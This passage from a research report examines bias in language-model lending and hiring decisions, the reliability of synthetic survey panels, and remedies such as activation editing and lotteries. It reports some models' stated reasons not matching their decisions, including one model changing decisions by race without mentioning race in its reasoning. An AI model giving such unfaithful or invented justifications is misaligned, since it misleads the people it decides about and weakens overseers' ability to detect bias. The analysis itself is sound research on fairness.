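The researchers examined 15 combinations of state and minority group. Llama 3.1 refused the minority-tract version of applications significantly more often than the White-tract version in all 15, the finance model did so in 13, Qwen in 11 and Mistral in two. The largest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of the applications as submitted and 34.0% of the same applications with a White tract. This gap is 20.6 percentage points when calculated from unrounded rates, and the impact ratio is about 0.69.

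Agarwal and colleagues used McNemar's test to decide which gaps were significant. The test counts only *discordant pairs*, in which the model approved one version and refused the other. If the neighbourhood made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way. Tripathy and Buckmann used the same test. In their study, Gemma 3 gave different answers in 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one. If the name made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 83% of the time.

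In the New York example, Llama 3.1 refused about 204 of 373 applications with the minority tract and 127 with the White one. Pairs in which it refused only the minority-tract version outnumbered the reverse by 77, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Mistral's gap for Black tracts in Georgia was only 1.3 points, but it was also statistically significant because there were 1,045 pairs. Qwen's gap of 11.3 points for Black tracts in California was not significant, because there were only 44 pairs and the gap amounted to five applications.

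### The same decision for different reasons

Agarwal and colleagues then looked at the pairs in which a model had refused both versions. Mistral had almost no gap in decisions, yet it gave significantly more reasons for refusing the minority-tract version in 12 of the 15 combinations. For Hispanic tracts in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons, compared with 2.56 for the same applicants in White tracts. It cited "Other" for 40 of these 78 applications (51.3%) with the Hispanic tract and 6 (7.7%) with the White one.

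A model can change its reasons without changing its decision because the two are separate outputs. An applicant with heavy debts may be so far from approval that the neighbourhood can't affect the decision. But the model also has to choose whether to list each of nine reasons, and a slight association between minority neighbourhoods and a reason such as missing paperwork may be enough to add it. The prompt asked for the decision first, so the model wrote its reasons to fit a decision it had already given, and they don't record how it reached that decision.

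Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. The finance model cited credit history in 52.6% of refusals for Black tracts in Georgia and 45.9% of those for the matching White tracts, although the prompt contained no information about credit history. Three models cited collateral more often for minority tracts in many of the combinations, even though the loan was the same percentage of the property's value in both versions. Qwen was more likely to call the application incomplete.

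Such reasons could harm a real applicant as much as a biased decision. Someone rejected because their debts are too high can pay some off before applying again, but if the letter wrongly cites their paperwork, they may waste months on that instead. If the only reason given is "Other", the applicant has nothing to correct or dispute.

The models' reasons also matched the original lenders' reasons poorly. Agarwal and colleagues scored each match by dividing the number of reasons that the model and the lender shared by the number that either gave. If a lender cites only debt and a model cites debt, collateral and "Other", the score is 1/3. Average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. Three models scored slightly lower on the minority-tract version, which suggests that they did not learn the extra reasons from lenders' practice. However, the average differences were at most 0.023, and a longer list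 lowers the score unless the added reasons match the lender's. The lenders had also seen credit scores and other facts that the models lacked, so a close match was unlikely.

### Instructions to be fair

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the test with three added instructions. The first reminded the model to obey the US law against discrimination in lending. The second told it to ignore the neighbourhood, and the third told it to act as an examiner who checks lenders' compliance with the law. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused the minority-tract version, averaged over the 15 combinations.

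| Instruction | Llama 3.1 | Finance model | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Obey the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Act as examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that no instruction worked for every model. The simplest, which told the models to ignore the neighbourhood, came closest. It more than halved the largest gap and made just one model, Qwen, slightly worse.

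The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusals. Without any instructions, models cited "Other" significantly more often for the minority tract in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group. The number rose to 35 with the reminder of the law and to 29 with the examiner role. With the reminder, Qwen gave fewer reasons for refusing applicants from Black tracts in Illinois than for refusing the same applicants in White tracts, but cited "Other" in 68.1% of cases compared with 41.7%, apparently replacing specific reasons with a vague one. Agarwal and colleagues' table shows that the instruction to ignore the neighbourhood reduced the number from 20 to 15, although they describe the rise in "Other" as a general effect of anti-bias prompts. With that instruction, however, Llama 3.1 began to cite credit history more often for minority tracts.

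Bowen and colleagues had more success with a simpler prompt. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" removed its gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates from 35 to 14 basis points. GPT-4 Turbo was a much more capable model, and a stated race may be easier to ignore than a percentage in a list of figures. Agarwal and colleagues also used a prompt format that the models had not been trained on, which may have weakened the instructions. Cook and Kazinnik suspect that such prompts can mask a bias without removing it, and Qwen's switch to "Other" may be an example.

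### From the experiment to actual lending

Lenders had refused every application in this audit, so the sample contains none of the strong applications that any model would approve. Bowen and colleagues found the largest gaps among applicants with weak finances, and a sample of refused applications probably has many of them. The gaps in this audit therefore don't estimate what would happen to ordinary borrowers, and Llama 3.1's average gap of 12 points can't be compared directly with the 2 points that Bhutta and colleagues could not explain in human decisions.

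The prompt also made the neighbourhood unusually prominent. Agarwal and colleagues call the neighbourhood a proxy for race, but the prompt gave its minority percentage as a number beside the applicant's income, so the model did not have to infer anything from an address. The prompt included no credit score, savings or employment history that might have outweighed that number. Llama 3.1 8B showed no gap when Tripathy and Buckmann gave it a name, a county and a credit score. The two tests differ in too many ways to show which change mattered, but their results are too mixed to support a simple verdict on the model.

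All four models were small enough to run on a single chip, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that lenders are more likely to use larger ones. No human reviewed the decisions. The study therefore shows that some small models respond to a neighbourhood's racial make-up when the prompt includes it, but not that any lender's decisions are biased in this way. The automated systems behind most American mortgages cannot use that information.

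The findings about reasons are closer to how a lender might use a language model. An underwriter who has already refused a loan could easily ask a model to draft the explanation from a file containing the applicant's name and address. A lender that checked only its approval rates would miss any bias in those drafts.

### After the first refusal

A borrower refused by one bank can apply to another, but the second bank may see the same credit record and use the same automated underwriting system. If an error in the record caused the first refusal, it could cause a second. Lenders that buy the same language-model tool could also share its mistakes, such as misreading irregular income on bank statements.

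Shared systems have advantages too. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* finds that automated underwriting is associated with smaller racial gaps in access to loans, though slightly larger gaps in cost. Lenders don't all follow the shared recommendation. Bhutta and colleagues found that some are much stricter than others with similar applicants, so someone rejected by one lender may be approved by another.

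Being refused a loan can also make another refusal more likely. Someone who can't get a loan can't build a repayment record, so their credit file stays thin and their score stays unreliable. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis". They present it as a consequence of their findings and do not estimate how many people it affects.

None of these lending studies measured how often the same person is refused by several lenders, although Bommasani and colleagues measured the equivalent for job applicants. The public mortgage records are anonymous, so researchers can't use them to follow a borrower between lenders. Credit-bureau records might make this possible, since they cover the same people over time. A study would also need to find out which of the people refused by every lender would have repaid, because several lenders can reject the same borrower for a good reason.

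## Can generated customers stand in for real ones?

Language models can predict fairly well which of several products people will like most on average. They are much less reliable at predicting how groups of customers differ or how much people within a group disagree. That is a problem for customer segmentation, in which a company divides its customers into groups and gives each group different products, prices or offers.

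Companies can use language models for segmentation in two ways. One is to group real customers by what they write in reviews, complaints and chats, often using an embedding model to compare the texts. The model may group customers by how they write instead of what they want. Suppose a phone company's customers who write in a second language all end up in one group, although some want a cheaper plan and others want a better signal. If the company offers the whole group a discount, it will lose money on those who would have paid full price for a better signal, and it will probably lose them as customers too. People who never write to the company won't appear in any group.

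The other way is to ask synthetic respondents what a segment wants. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) report in *Necessary for What?* that market-research firms now sell panels of such respondents. They also report that in 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, built "digital twins" of its survey participants by giving a model each person's demographic profile and earlier answers. If the simulated answers are wrong, a company may drop a product that people want, set a price that few will pay or advertise to the wrong group.

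### The wrong customers or the wrong answers

A synthetic panel can be wrong because it contains the wrong mix of customers or because it gives the wrong answers for them. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, separate the two errors with a formula. For a panel divided into groups, it is

real demand − panel's estimate = Σ (real share − panel share) × real answer + Σ panel share × (real answer − panel's answer)

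where Σ means adding up over all the groups. The first sum is the error from the mix and the second is the error from the answers. Here is an invented example:

| | Share of real customers | Would really buy | Share of panel | Would buy, according to panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 50% | 20% | 80% | 35% |
| Older | 50% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 30% | 100% | 36% |

The panel overestimates demand by 6 points. The formula divides this error as follows:

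- mix: (0.5 − 0.8) × 20 + (0.5 − 0.2) × 40 = +6
- answers: 0.8 × (20 − 35) + 0.2 × (40 − 40) = −12

The panel has too many young people, who are less likely to buy, and this alone would have made the estimate 6 points too low. But the panel also exaggerates young people's interest, which makes the estimate 12 points too high, so the two errors partly cancel out.

If the company corrects only the mix, by giving each age group half the weight, the estimate becomes 37.5%, further from the truth than before. If it corrects only the answers, the estimate is 24%, 6 points too low. It has to correct both to get the true figure of 30%.

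The error in the comparison may also matter more than the error in the total. Age makes little difference in the panel (35% and 40%), so the company might spend as much on advertising to young people as to older people, who are actually twice as likely to buy.

The mix of customers in the panel is easier to correct than their answers. A company that knows its customers' ages can reweight the panel to match, provided the panel has enough members in each age group. Correcting the answers requires answers from real customers.

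The mix of people is likely to be worst when a company lets the model invent them. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and had them describe a person to match each one. About 99% of the people GPT-4o described were White and 0.1% were conservative. The questionnaires were simulated, based on a group of young people who were 79% women. Only 26% of the people GPT-4o described were women, compared with 91% for GPT-3.5. A company can avoid this by taking the profiles from its own customer records, but the model's answers may still be wrong.

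### Groups in which everyone agrees

One common error in the answers is that people in the same group agree too much. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, studied this with a large American election survey from 2020. They divided its 6,475 respondents into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion, and prompted models to answer as a member of each, such as a Hispanic Catholic man with a graduate degree. They then used the probability the model gave each answer as its estimate of the subgroup's opinions. The table shows the percentage of subgroups in which more than 95% gave the same answer:

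| | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Real survey | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | nearly 100% |

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had 30% on abortion, so not every model was more uniform than the survey on this measure. But the 95% cut-off is arbitrary, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and the survey's figures are probably too high because its subgroups averaged only 16 people, and a subgroup of one is always unanimous. Larger samples would probably have shown more disagreement among real people and a bigger difference from the models.

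The answers also changed with the level of detail in the prompt. When the prompt gave only a person's sex, GPT-4's main answer was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When it also gave race, education and religion, and the researchers combined the subgroups in their real proportions, the main answer was that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. This can't happen in a real survey, because the subgroups' answers always add up to the whole group's. A company could therefore get two different accounts of women's views from the same model, depending on how much detail its prompts included.

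Li and colleagues suggest that models give the majority view because it is the best guess about any one person. If 60% of a group hold a view, a model that always gives that view matches a random member 60% of the time, while a model that reproduces the 60/40 split matches 52% of the time. But the first stage of training rewards a model for matching the proportions in its training text, so preference training, which makes majority views more dominant in a model's answers, is a likelier cause.

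Flattening can mislead a company even when the average is right. Suppose half of a group would pay up to £10 for a product and the other half up to £20. A generated panel in which everyone would pay up to £15 has the correct average. If the company charges £15, it will expect 100 customers to bring in £1,500, but only 50 of them will buy, so it will get £750. It would have earned £1,000 by charging either £10 or £20.

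*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies that used language models to simulate people. Most compared the results with real data, but fewer than half checked whether the simulated people varied as much as real ones. Most of those that checked found less variation.

### Differences between groups

Early work on simulated survey respondents found that good overall results could hide failures in particular groups. Tigre and Souto summarise two of these studies. Argyle and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 answer as participants in American election surveys and reported overall correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, but the correlation for political independents in 2020 was about 0.02. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, compared how simulated and real opinions vary with characteristics such as age and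 party. The strength of the relationship differed significantly in 48% of cases. In about a third of those, the relationship was reversed, so that an opinion more common among older people, for example, would appear more common among younger ones.

Tigre and Souto used the data from Bisbee and colleagues to compare three models. The table shows average ratings of the Democratic Party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

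| | Real people | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 73.4 | 90.3 | 84.2 | 55.1 |
| Independents | 42.2 | 58.7 | 56.6 | 39.3 |
| Republicans | 21.7 | 19.0 | 33.0 | 24.7 |

All three models ranked the groups in the right order, but their estimates of the gap between them varied widely. The real gap between Democrats and Republicans was 52 points, which GPT-3.5 overestimated at 71 and Falcon underestimated at 30. GPT-4 got the gap almost exactly right, but its ratings were about 11 points too high for both parties. If a company tried several models and they all ranked its customer segments in the same order, it would still not know how large the differences between segments were.

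Amidei and colleagues cite a paper whose title names two faults, *Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025). Misportraying a group means giving the wrong typical view, and flattening it means leaving out the range of views within it. A company that corrected a model's average answer for a group would fix only the misportrayal.

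Newer models still have these problems. Wang, Shan and Ku tested 14 models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, on a Pew survey about economic inequality, and 11 of them also on an international survey about national identity. Each model received eight of a person's earlier answers and predicted the others. The models made demographic groups look more alike than they are. They preserved differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes towards government and inequality. The errors were greatest for religious and ethnic groups, and larger models also made these errors.

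The researchers also varied the demographic profile supplied with the earlier answers. Adding a person's real profile barely improved predictions of that person's answers. It did improve estimates for the whole population, but with the 11 open-weight models (which anyone can download), most of that improvement remained when the profile came from a census record or an invented person. Only comparisons between groups required the person's own profile.

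Even then, the differences between groups came mostly from the demographic labels. Wang, Shan and Ku tested this by giving each synthetic respondent a randomly chosen person's profile and grouping the answers by that profile. Each group then contained a random selection of people, so the groups would have differed little if the models had relied on the earlier answers. But the researchers found more group differences this way than when they grouped the same answers by people's real characteristics.

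A common way to check a synthetic panel is to see whether it reproduces known differences between groups. A model can pass this check by answering from the label "aged 65 or over" and ignoring what it has been told about the particular person. It may then wrongly predict older customers' views of a new product if those views don't follow the stereotype.

### Which product will sell best?

The best evidence for synthetic customers concerns average interest in products. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which a total of 9,300 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. For each participant, the researchers prompted GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer as a person with the same characteristics, such as age and income.

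When researchers asked for a number from 1 to 5, the models mostly gave the safe answer of 3, while real people mostly chose 4 or 5. So the researchers had the models write a short reply instead, such as "I'd probably buy it". An embedding model compared this reply with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and spread the rating over the five points according to how closely the reply matched each statement. With GPT-4o, this raised the similarity between the simulated and real distributions of ratings from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

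Maier and colleagues compared the average ratings of the 57 products to find out whether the synthetic panel favoured the same ones as real people. Even two groups of real people would not agree perfectly, especially as most of the products averaged close to 4, so the researchers randomly split the participants in each survey in half and used the correlation between the halves as the highest attainable value. For example, if the halves had a correlation of 0.70 and the panel's correlation with real people was 0.63, the panel would have reached 90% of what was attainable. The new method reached about 90% with both models. Asking GPT-4o for a number reached about 80%, despite the unrealistic distribution.

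When the researchers left out all personal characteristics, Gemini's distribution of ratings matched the real one even better (0.91), but its ratings reached only 50% of the attainable correlation. Gemini rated nearly everything highly, as real people do, but didn't pick out the products they liked most, so a company that checked only the distribution would have chosen the worse panel.

Maier and colleagues warn against relying on their method for subgroups. The models reproduced some differences by age and income, but did not consistently reproduce those by sex, region or ethnicity. The researchers also adjusted the reference statements by hand using the same 57 surveys, so the method may do less well on other surveys. Some of the researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products, and the rest work for a consultancy. They suggest the method works because people discuss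 personal care products so much online, and they expect it to fail for products the training data hardly covers.

### Copies of individual people

A company might try to get more reliable segments by simulating each customer from everything it knows about them, then adding up the results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested such simulations, called digital twins, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, from willingness to share a news article to attitudes towards hiring algorithms. They built each twin by giving a model one person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both the person and the twin new questions.

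In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who score higher than others have twins that also score higher than other twins.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
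| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model was 75% accurate, but it scored almost as well when it received no information about the person, because an answer near the middle of the scale is rarely far off. The correlation of 0.20 is more informative. It means that a twin's answer accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

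Averaging the twins' answers did not solve the problem. Their average differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculated that a company would get an equally accurate average by surveying roughly ten real people.

These results are compatible with those of Maier and colleagues, because a panel that rates every product half a point too low can still rank the products correctly, and errors about individuals can cancel out in an average. Accuracy also depends on the subject. Tigre and Souto analysed an earlier set of answers from twins based on the same people and found that the twins would have bought grocery products at the listed prices 43.1% of the time, compared with 44.1% for the real people. The twins did much worse at reproducing errors in reasoning, such as judging a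 detailed story to be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Their answers were too logical, which could matter to a company testing how customers respond to a discount or a misleadingly high "original" price.

Tests with other kinds of personal data have had better results. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that resembles the records a company might collect over many years. They simulated 500 participants with three open-weight models and tested them on 183 questions. When the models had only basic demographic facts, the correlation between simulated and real answers was 0.25 to 0.36, depending on the model and prompt. When they also had more than 700 other answers from each person, it reached 0.59 in the best case.

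This improvement is partly due to the kinds of questions asked. Only 3.8% of them, or about seven, covered attitudes, values or personality. Many of the others asked for facts about jobs, housing, income or migration, which a model can often infer from related facts. For example, a retired person probably doesn't have a long commute. Inferring such facts is easier than predicting what the same person would think of a new kind of insurance.

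Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe a study by Park and colleagues (2026), who built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The researchers divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the real person answered the same questions two weeks apart. On a general social survey, the twins scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 for simulations based only on demographics. On economic games, in which people make choices about money, the twins scored 0.66. The interviews therefore seem to add useful information, but a company saves little by simulating its customers if it has to interview each one for two hours first.

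### Correcting the panel with real answers

A company can ask a small number of real customers the same question and use the difference to correct the panel. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested this on three survey questions, about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. The corrected estimate is

λ × average synthetic answer + average of (real answer − λ × synthetic answer for the same person)

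where the second average covers only the real people surveyed, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the synthetic answers get. At 0, the formula ignores them and gives the ordinary survey result.

Without the correction, the estimates from four small models were wrong by 35% to 86% on average, depending on how the researchers prompted or trained the models. With 100 real answers and the best value of λ, the average error fell to between 2.8% and 5.4%. But the best λ was only 0.05 to 0.3 on average, so the formula gave the synthetic answers little weight. The best method made 100 real answers about as informative as 107 on average, and 114 at most, so a company could get the same benefit by asking 7 to 14 more people.

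A correction for the whole population can also make some groups worse. In the example with young and older customers, suppose the company has already corrected the mix, so the panel's estimate is 37.5%. It then surveys real customers, finds that 30% would buy, and subtracts 7.5 points from every group:

| | Would really buy | Panel | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 20% | 35% | 27.5% |
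| Older | 40% | 40% | 32.5% |
| All | 30% | 37.5% | 30% |

The total is now exactly right. The estimate for young customers has improved, but the one for older customers, which was correct, is now 7.5 points too low, because the correction applies to everyone while the panel was wrong only about young customers.

Krsteski and colleagues found this pattern in their data on daily calorie intake. A correction for the whole population lowered the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7%, but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. The error fell in six of the seven groups they examined.

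Each segment can be corrected separately if there are enough real answers from it, but the small segments that are most expensive to survey are also the hardest to correct. If a segment makes up 5% of customers, a survey of 100 people will include about five people from it. If 30% of customers would buy, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 answers and about 20 with five.

The real customers must also be representative. Tigre and Souto propose a method for cases in which many people ignore the survey. A statistical model first predicts an answer for everyone the company invited, using the synthetic answer as one of its inputs. The method then adds a correction for each person who responded:

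(real answer − predicted answer) / probability of responding

The estimate is the average over everyone invited. If one in four older customers responds, each respondent's correction counts four times, to make up for the three who didn't respond.

This works only if the company has a complete list of the people it invited, with their characteristics and a record of who responded. Every kind of customer must also have had some chance of responding. Among customers with the same recorded characteristics, those who responded must have the same views on average as those who didn't.

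The last condition is the hardest to check, because the company doesn't know what the people who didn't respond would have answered. Tigre and Souto tested the method by hiding some of the real answers in two existing datasets. When the chance of responding depended only on recorded characteristics, the estimates were almost exactly right. When it depended on the answer itself, as it would if people who liked a product were more willing to take part, the estimates of political ratings were off by 5 to 6 points on the 100-point scale. In these cases, the method's 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained it at most 4% of the time. Neither dataset included people who had really ignored an invitation, so the method hasn't been tested on real nonresponse.

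Tigre and Souto found that in an earlier version of the method, the correction for wrong answers cancelled out algebraically. The estimates had looked accurate because they stayed close to the average of the real answers. A company testing a correction should therefore compare its estimates with those from the real answers alone, as well as with those from the uncorrected panel.

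## Which remedies work?

Most remedies address only one of the three faults. The remedies a company can use also depend on how much of the model it controls. A developer can change the training data, while an employer that rents access to a finished model can change only the prompt and what it does with the answer.

### More data or a different goal

Adding examples from a rare group is the most direct remedy for a performance disparity, and tests of marking software for English learners suggested that it can also reduce amplification. The hard part is collecting the examples. Companies that correct a synthetic panel with real answers have the same problem, because they get few answers from small segments. Developers can instead count each rare example several times. This takes almost no effort but adds no new information, and it barely helped when credit files contained too few facts about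 each person.

A developer can also change the goal of training. Ordinary training minimises the average error, while *worst-group training* minimises the error of whichever group has the highest. Here is an invented example with 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B:

| | Error for A | Error for B | Average error | Worst group's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 25% | 7.0% | 25% |
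| Model 2 | 8% | 12% | 8.4% | 12% |

Ordinary training would choose Model 1, and worst-group training would choose Model 2. Model 2 makes 13 fewer mistakes than Model 1 about people in group B but 27 more about people in group A. The worst-group goal also depends only on the error rate for the worst-served group, so a model with a 12% error rate for both groups would score as well as Model 2 despite making 36 more mistakes.

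Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that worst-group training fails when applied on its own to a large neural network. Such a network can memorise its training data, so its training error is close to zero for every group and its mistakes appear only on new examples. Training then has no worst group left to improve. The researchers therefore made memorising harder, either by penalising large parameters more heavily than usual or by stopping training early. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

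Those networks were much smaller than today's language models, and an employer can't retrain a commercial model in this way. The method also requires the developer to define the groups in advance and know which group each training example belongs to. Companies often don't have that information. In the pymetrics data, for example, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race.

### Hiding names

An employer can remove names, photographs and pronouns from a CV before a model or a recruiter sees it. This prevents a direct reaction to the name but leaves proxies, such as employment gaps or word choice.

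Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact suitable candidates. The search results don't show a candidate's name, photograph, date of birth or sex. Even so, when recruiters searched without AI, women in the database were 0.81 times as likely as men to be contacted.

Jobindex also has a non-generative recommender that scores how well the text of a CV matches a job advertisement. The ratio for its top candidates was 0.70. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the recommender learned from choices recruiters made when they could still see names and photographs.

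The mix of jobs may explain part of both gaps, because the ratios compare the people selected with everyone in the database, not with those qualified for each job. If most vacancies were in engineering, for example, even a fair recruiter would contact more men. But the mix of jobs can't be the whole explanation, since recruiters favoured men in about 85% of the 87 job categories when Kaya and Bogers compared candidates within each one.

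### Prompts that work only in simple tests

Telling a model not to discriminate is the easiest remedy to try. In the lending experiments it helped some models and made others worse. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such an instruction can work in a simple test and fail in a more realistic one.

One study took 111 real CVs from the information technology sector, changed the names to signal race and sex, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. When the prompt contained little else, the models selected Black and White candidates for interviews at nearly the same rate.

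The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. With details about Meta, the gap was 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Differences between the sexes were generally smaller and favoured women. The largest gaps were about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and up to 15 points for particular combinations of model, company and instruction.

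An employer could hardly have predicted when a racial gap would appear. The gap found with Meta's details in the prompt disappeared when the three commercial models had to reason before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks removed the language about diversity from Meta's description, which suggests that this language was not the main cause.

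Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the bias either, so an employer could not have relied on it to detect discrimination. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 of the CVs when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and it never mentioned race or sex in its reasoning for those CVs.

### Editing the model itself

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed how the models represent race and sex. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers gave the models invented scenarios about people of different races and calculated the average activations for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction that stands for race. They did the same for sex. For each direction, they then changed the activations as follows:

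v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list of activations, u is the direction (scaled to a length of 1), v·u measures how far v lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. Suppose White candidates average 3 along the race direction and Black candidates average 1. The edit sets this value to 2 for every candidate and leaves the rest of v unchanged. The software does this at every layer and for every token while the model runs, so nobody has to retrain the model.

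In four open-weight models, this edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It has a clear advantage over hiding names, because it also worked when the CVs contained no names but mentioned a college. On those CVs, the unedited models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. An edit based on names reduced that gap too, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college.

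The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. These scores are weak evidence of whether an edited model still recognises a good candidate. In tests where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the share of candidates they accepted by at most 1.8 points. A simpler edit, which removed the direction altogether, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

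The method requires access to the model's activations, so an employer can edit a model it has downloaded, but not GPT-4o or Claude, which it reaches over the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic, where Marks works, could edit those models themselves. The tests covered only Black and White candidates and men and women, so the edit would probably do nothing for older or disabled applicants unless someone found the corresponding directions. The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt to edit out race in two small models, which removed about half the bias and worked poorly when the prompt changed, so their results need repeating with other prompts and newer models.

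### Asking several models

Uniform decisions need different remedies. If every firm uses the same edited model, it may treat men and women equally and still reject the same people everywhere.

One idea is to ask several models and take the majority answer. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, so using three models costs more without improving accuracy.

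In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the answers right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Shared mistakes make voting much less accurate. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time but made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

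At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer about as often. The figure therefore doesn't support the paper's suggestion that the models collectively know the answer. Using the models together would also require a way to tell which one is right on each question.

A vote can also make decisions more uniform. If ten firms poll the same 15 models, they will all get the same result for an applicant, whereas ten firms that each chose a different model would sometimes disagree. But the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues showed that choosing different models has limited benefits.

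Using a second model to check the first has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the answers of others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. The effect was especially strong for some models from the same company. An employer that audits its screening tool with another language model could therefore miss any mistake that both models make.

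### Drawing lots

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) develops in detail Kathleen Creel's suggestion of adding randomness to screening. It starts from the philosopher John Broome's view that people can have a claim to something scarce, and that one person's slightly stronger claim shouldn't leave everyone else with no chance. A lottery in which stronger claims get better odds gives each person some chance.

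A lottery open to every candidate would sometimes give a kidney to a patient with a 1% chance of survival instead of one with a 99% chance, which few people would call fair. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a partial lottery, in which the strongest candidates are selected outright and only those near the cut-off enter the draw.

Suppose four firms use the same model to rank 200 applicants, and each has 50 interviews to offer. Without a lottery, the top 50 applicants get four interviews each and the other 150 get none. With a partial lottery, each firm interviews the top 25 and separately draws 25 more from the next 50, with equal odds for each. An applicant in this middle group then has a 1 in 16 chance of getting no interview, and the total number of people without one falls from 150 to about 128.

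The lottery works only if each firm draws names separately. If the vendor drew the names once and sent all four firms the same list, 150 people would again get no interview. The lottery also doesn't help the bottom 125 applicants. The accountant from Nigeria would benefit if the model slightly underrated her qualification, but not if it put her near the bottom. As Hedden and Raghavan argue, spreading interviews more widely doesn't create more jobs.

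In simulations by Jain and colleagues, a partial lottery that made each decision-maker's choices about 2% worse reduced systemic rejection by more than 20% when there were at least three decision-makers. They also used records from 2003 to simulate helping unemployed people in Switzerland who were likely to stay out of work for a year or more. When models chose the 25% of people they rated most at risk, 63.3% of those chosen did stay out of work that long, compared with 44% of everyone in the data. Raffling half the places among people near the cut-off lowered the 63.3% figure by only 0.8 percentage points.

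The loss from using a lottery was so small because the models could barely distinguish between people near the cut-off. The loss will be larger where a score is much more accurate.

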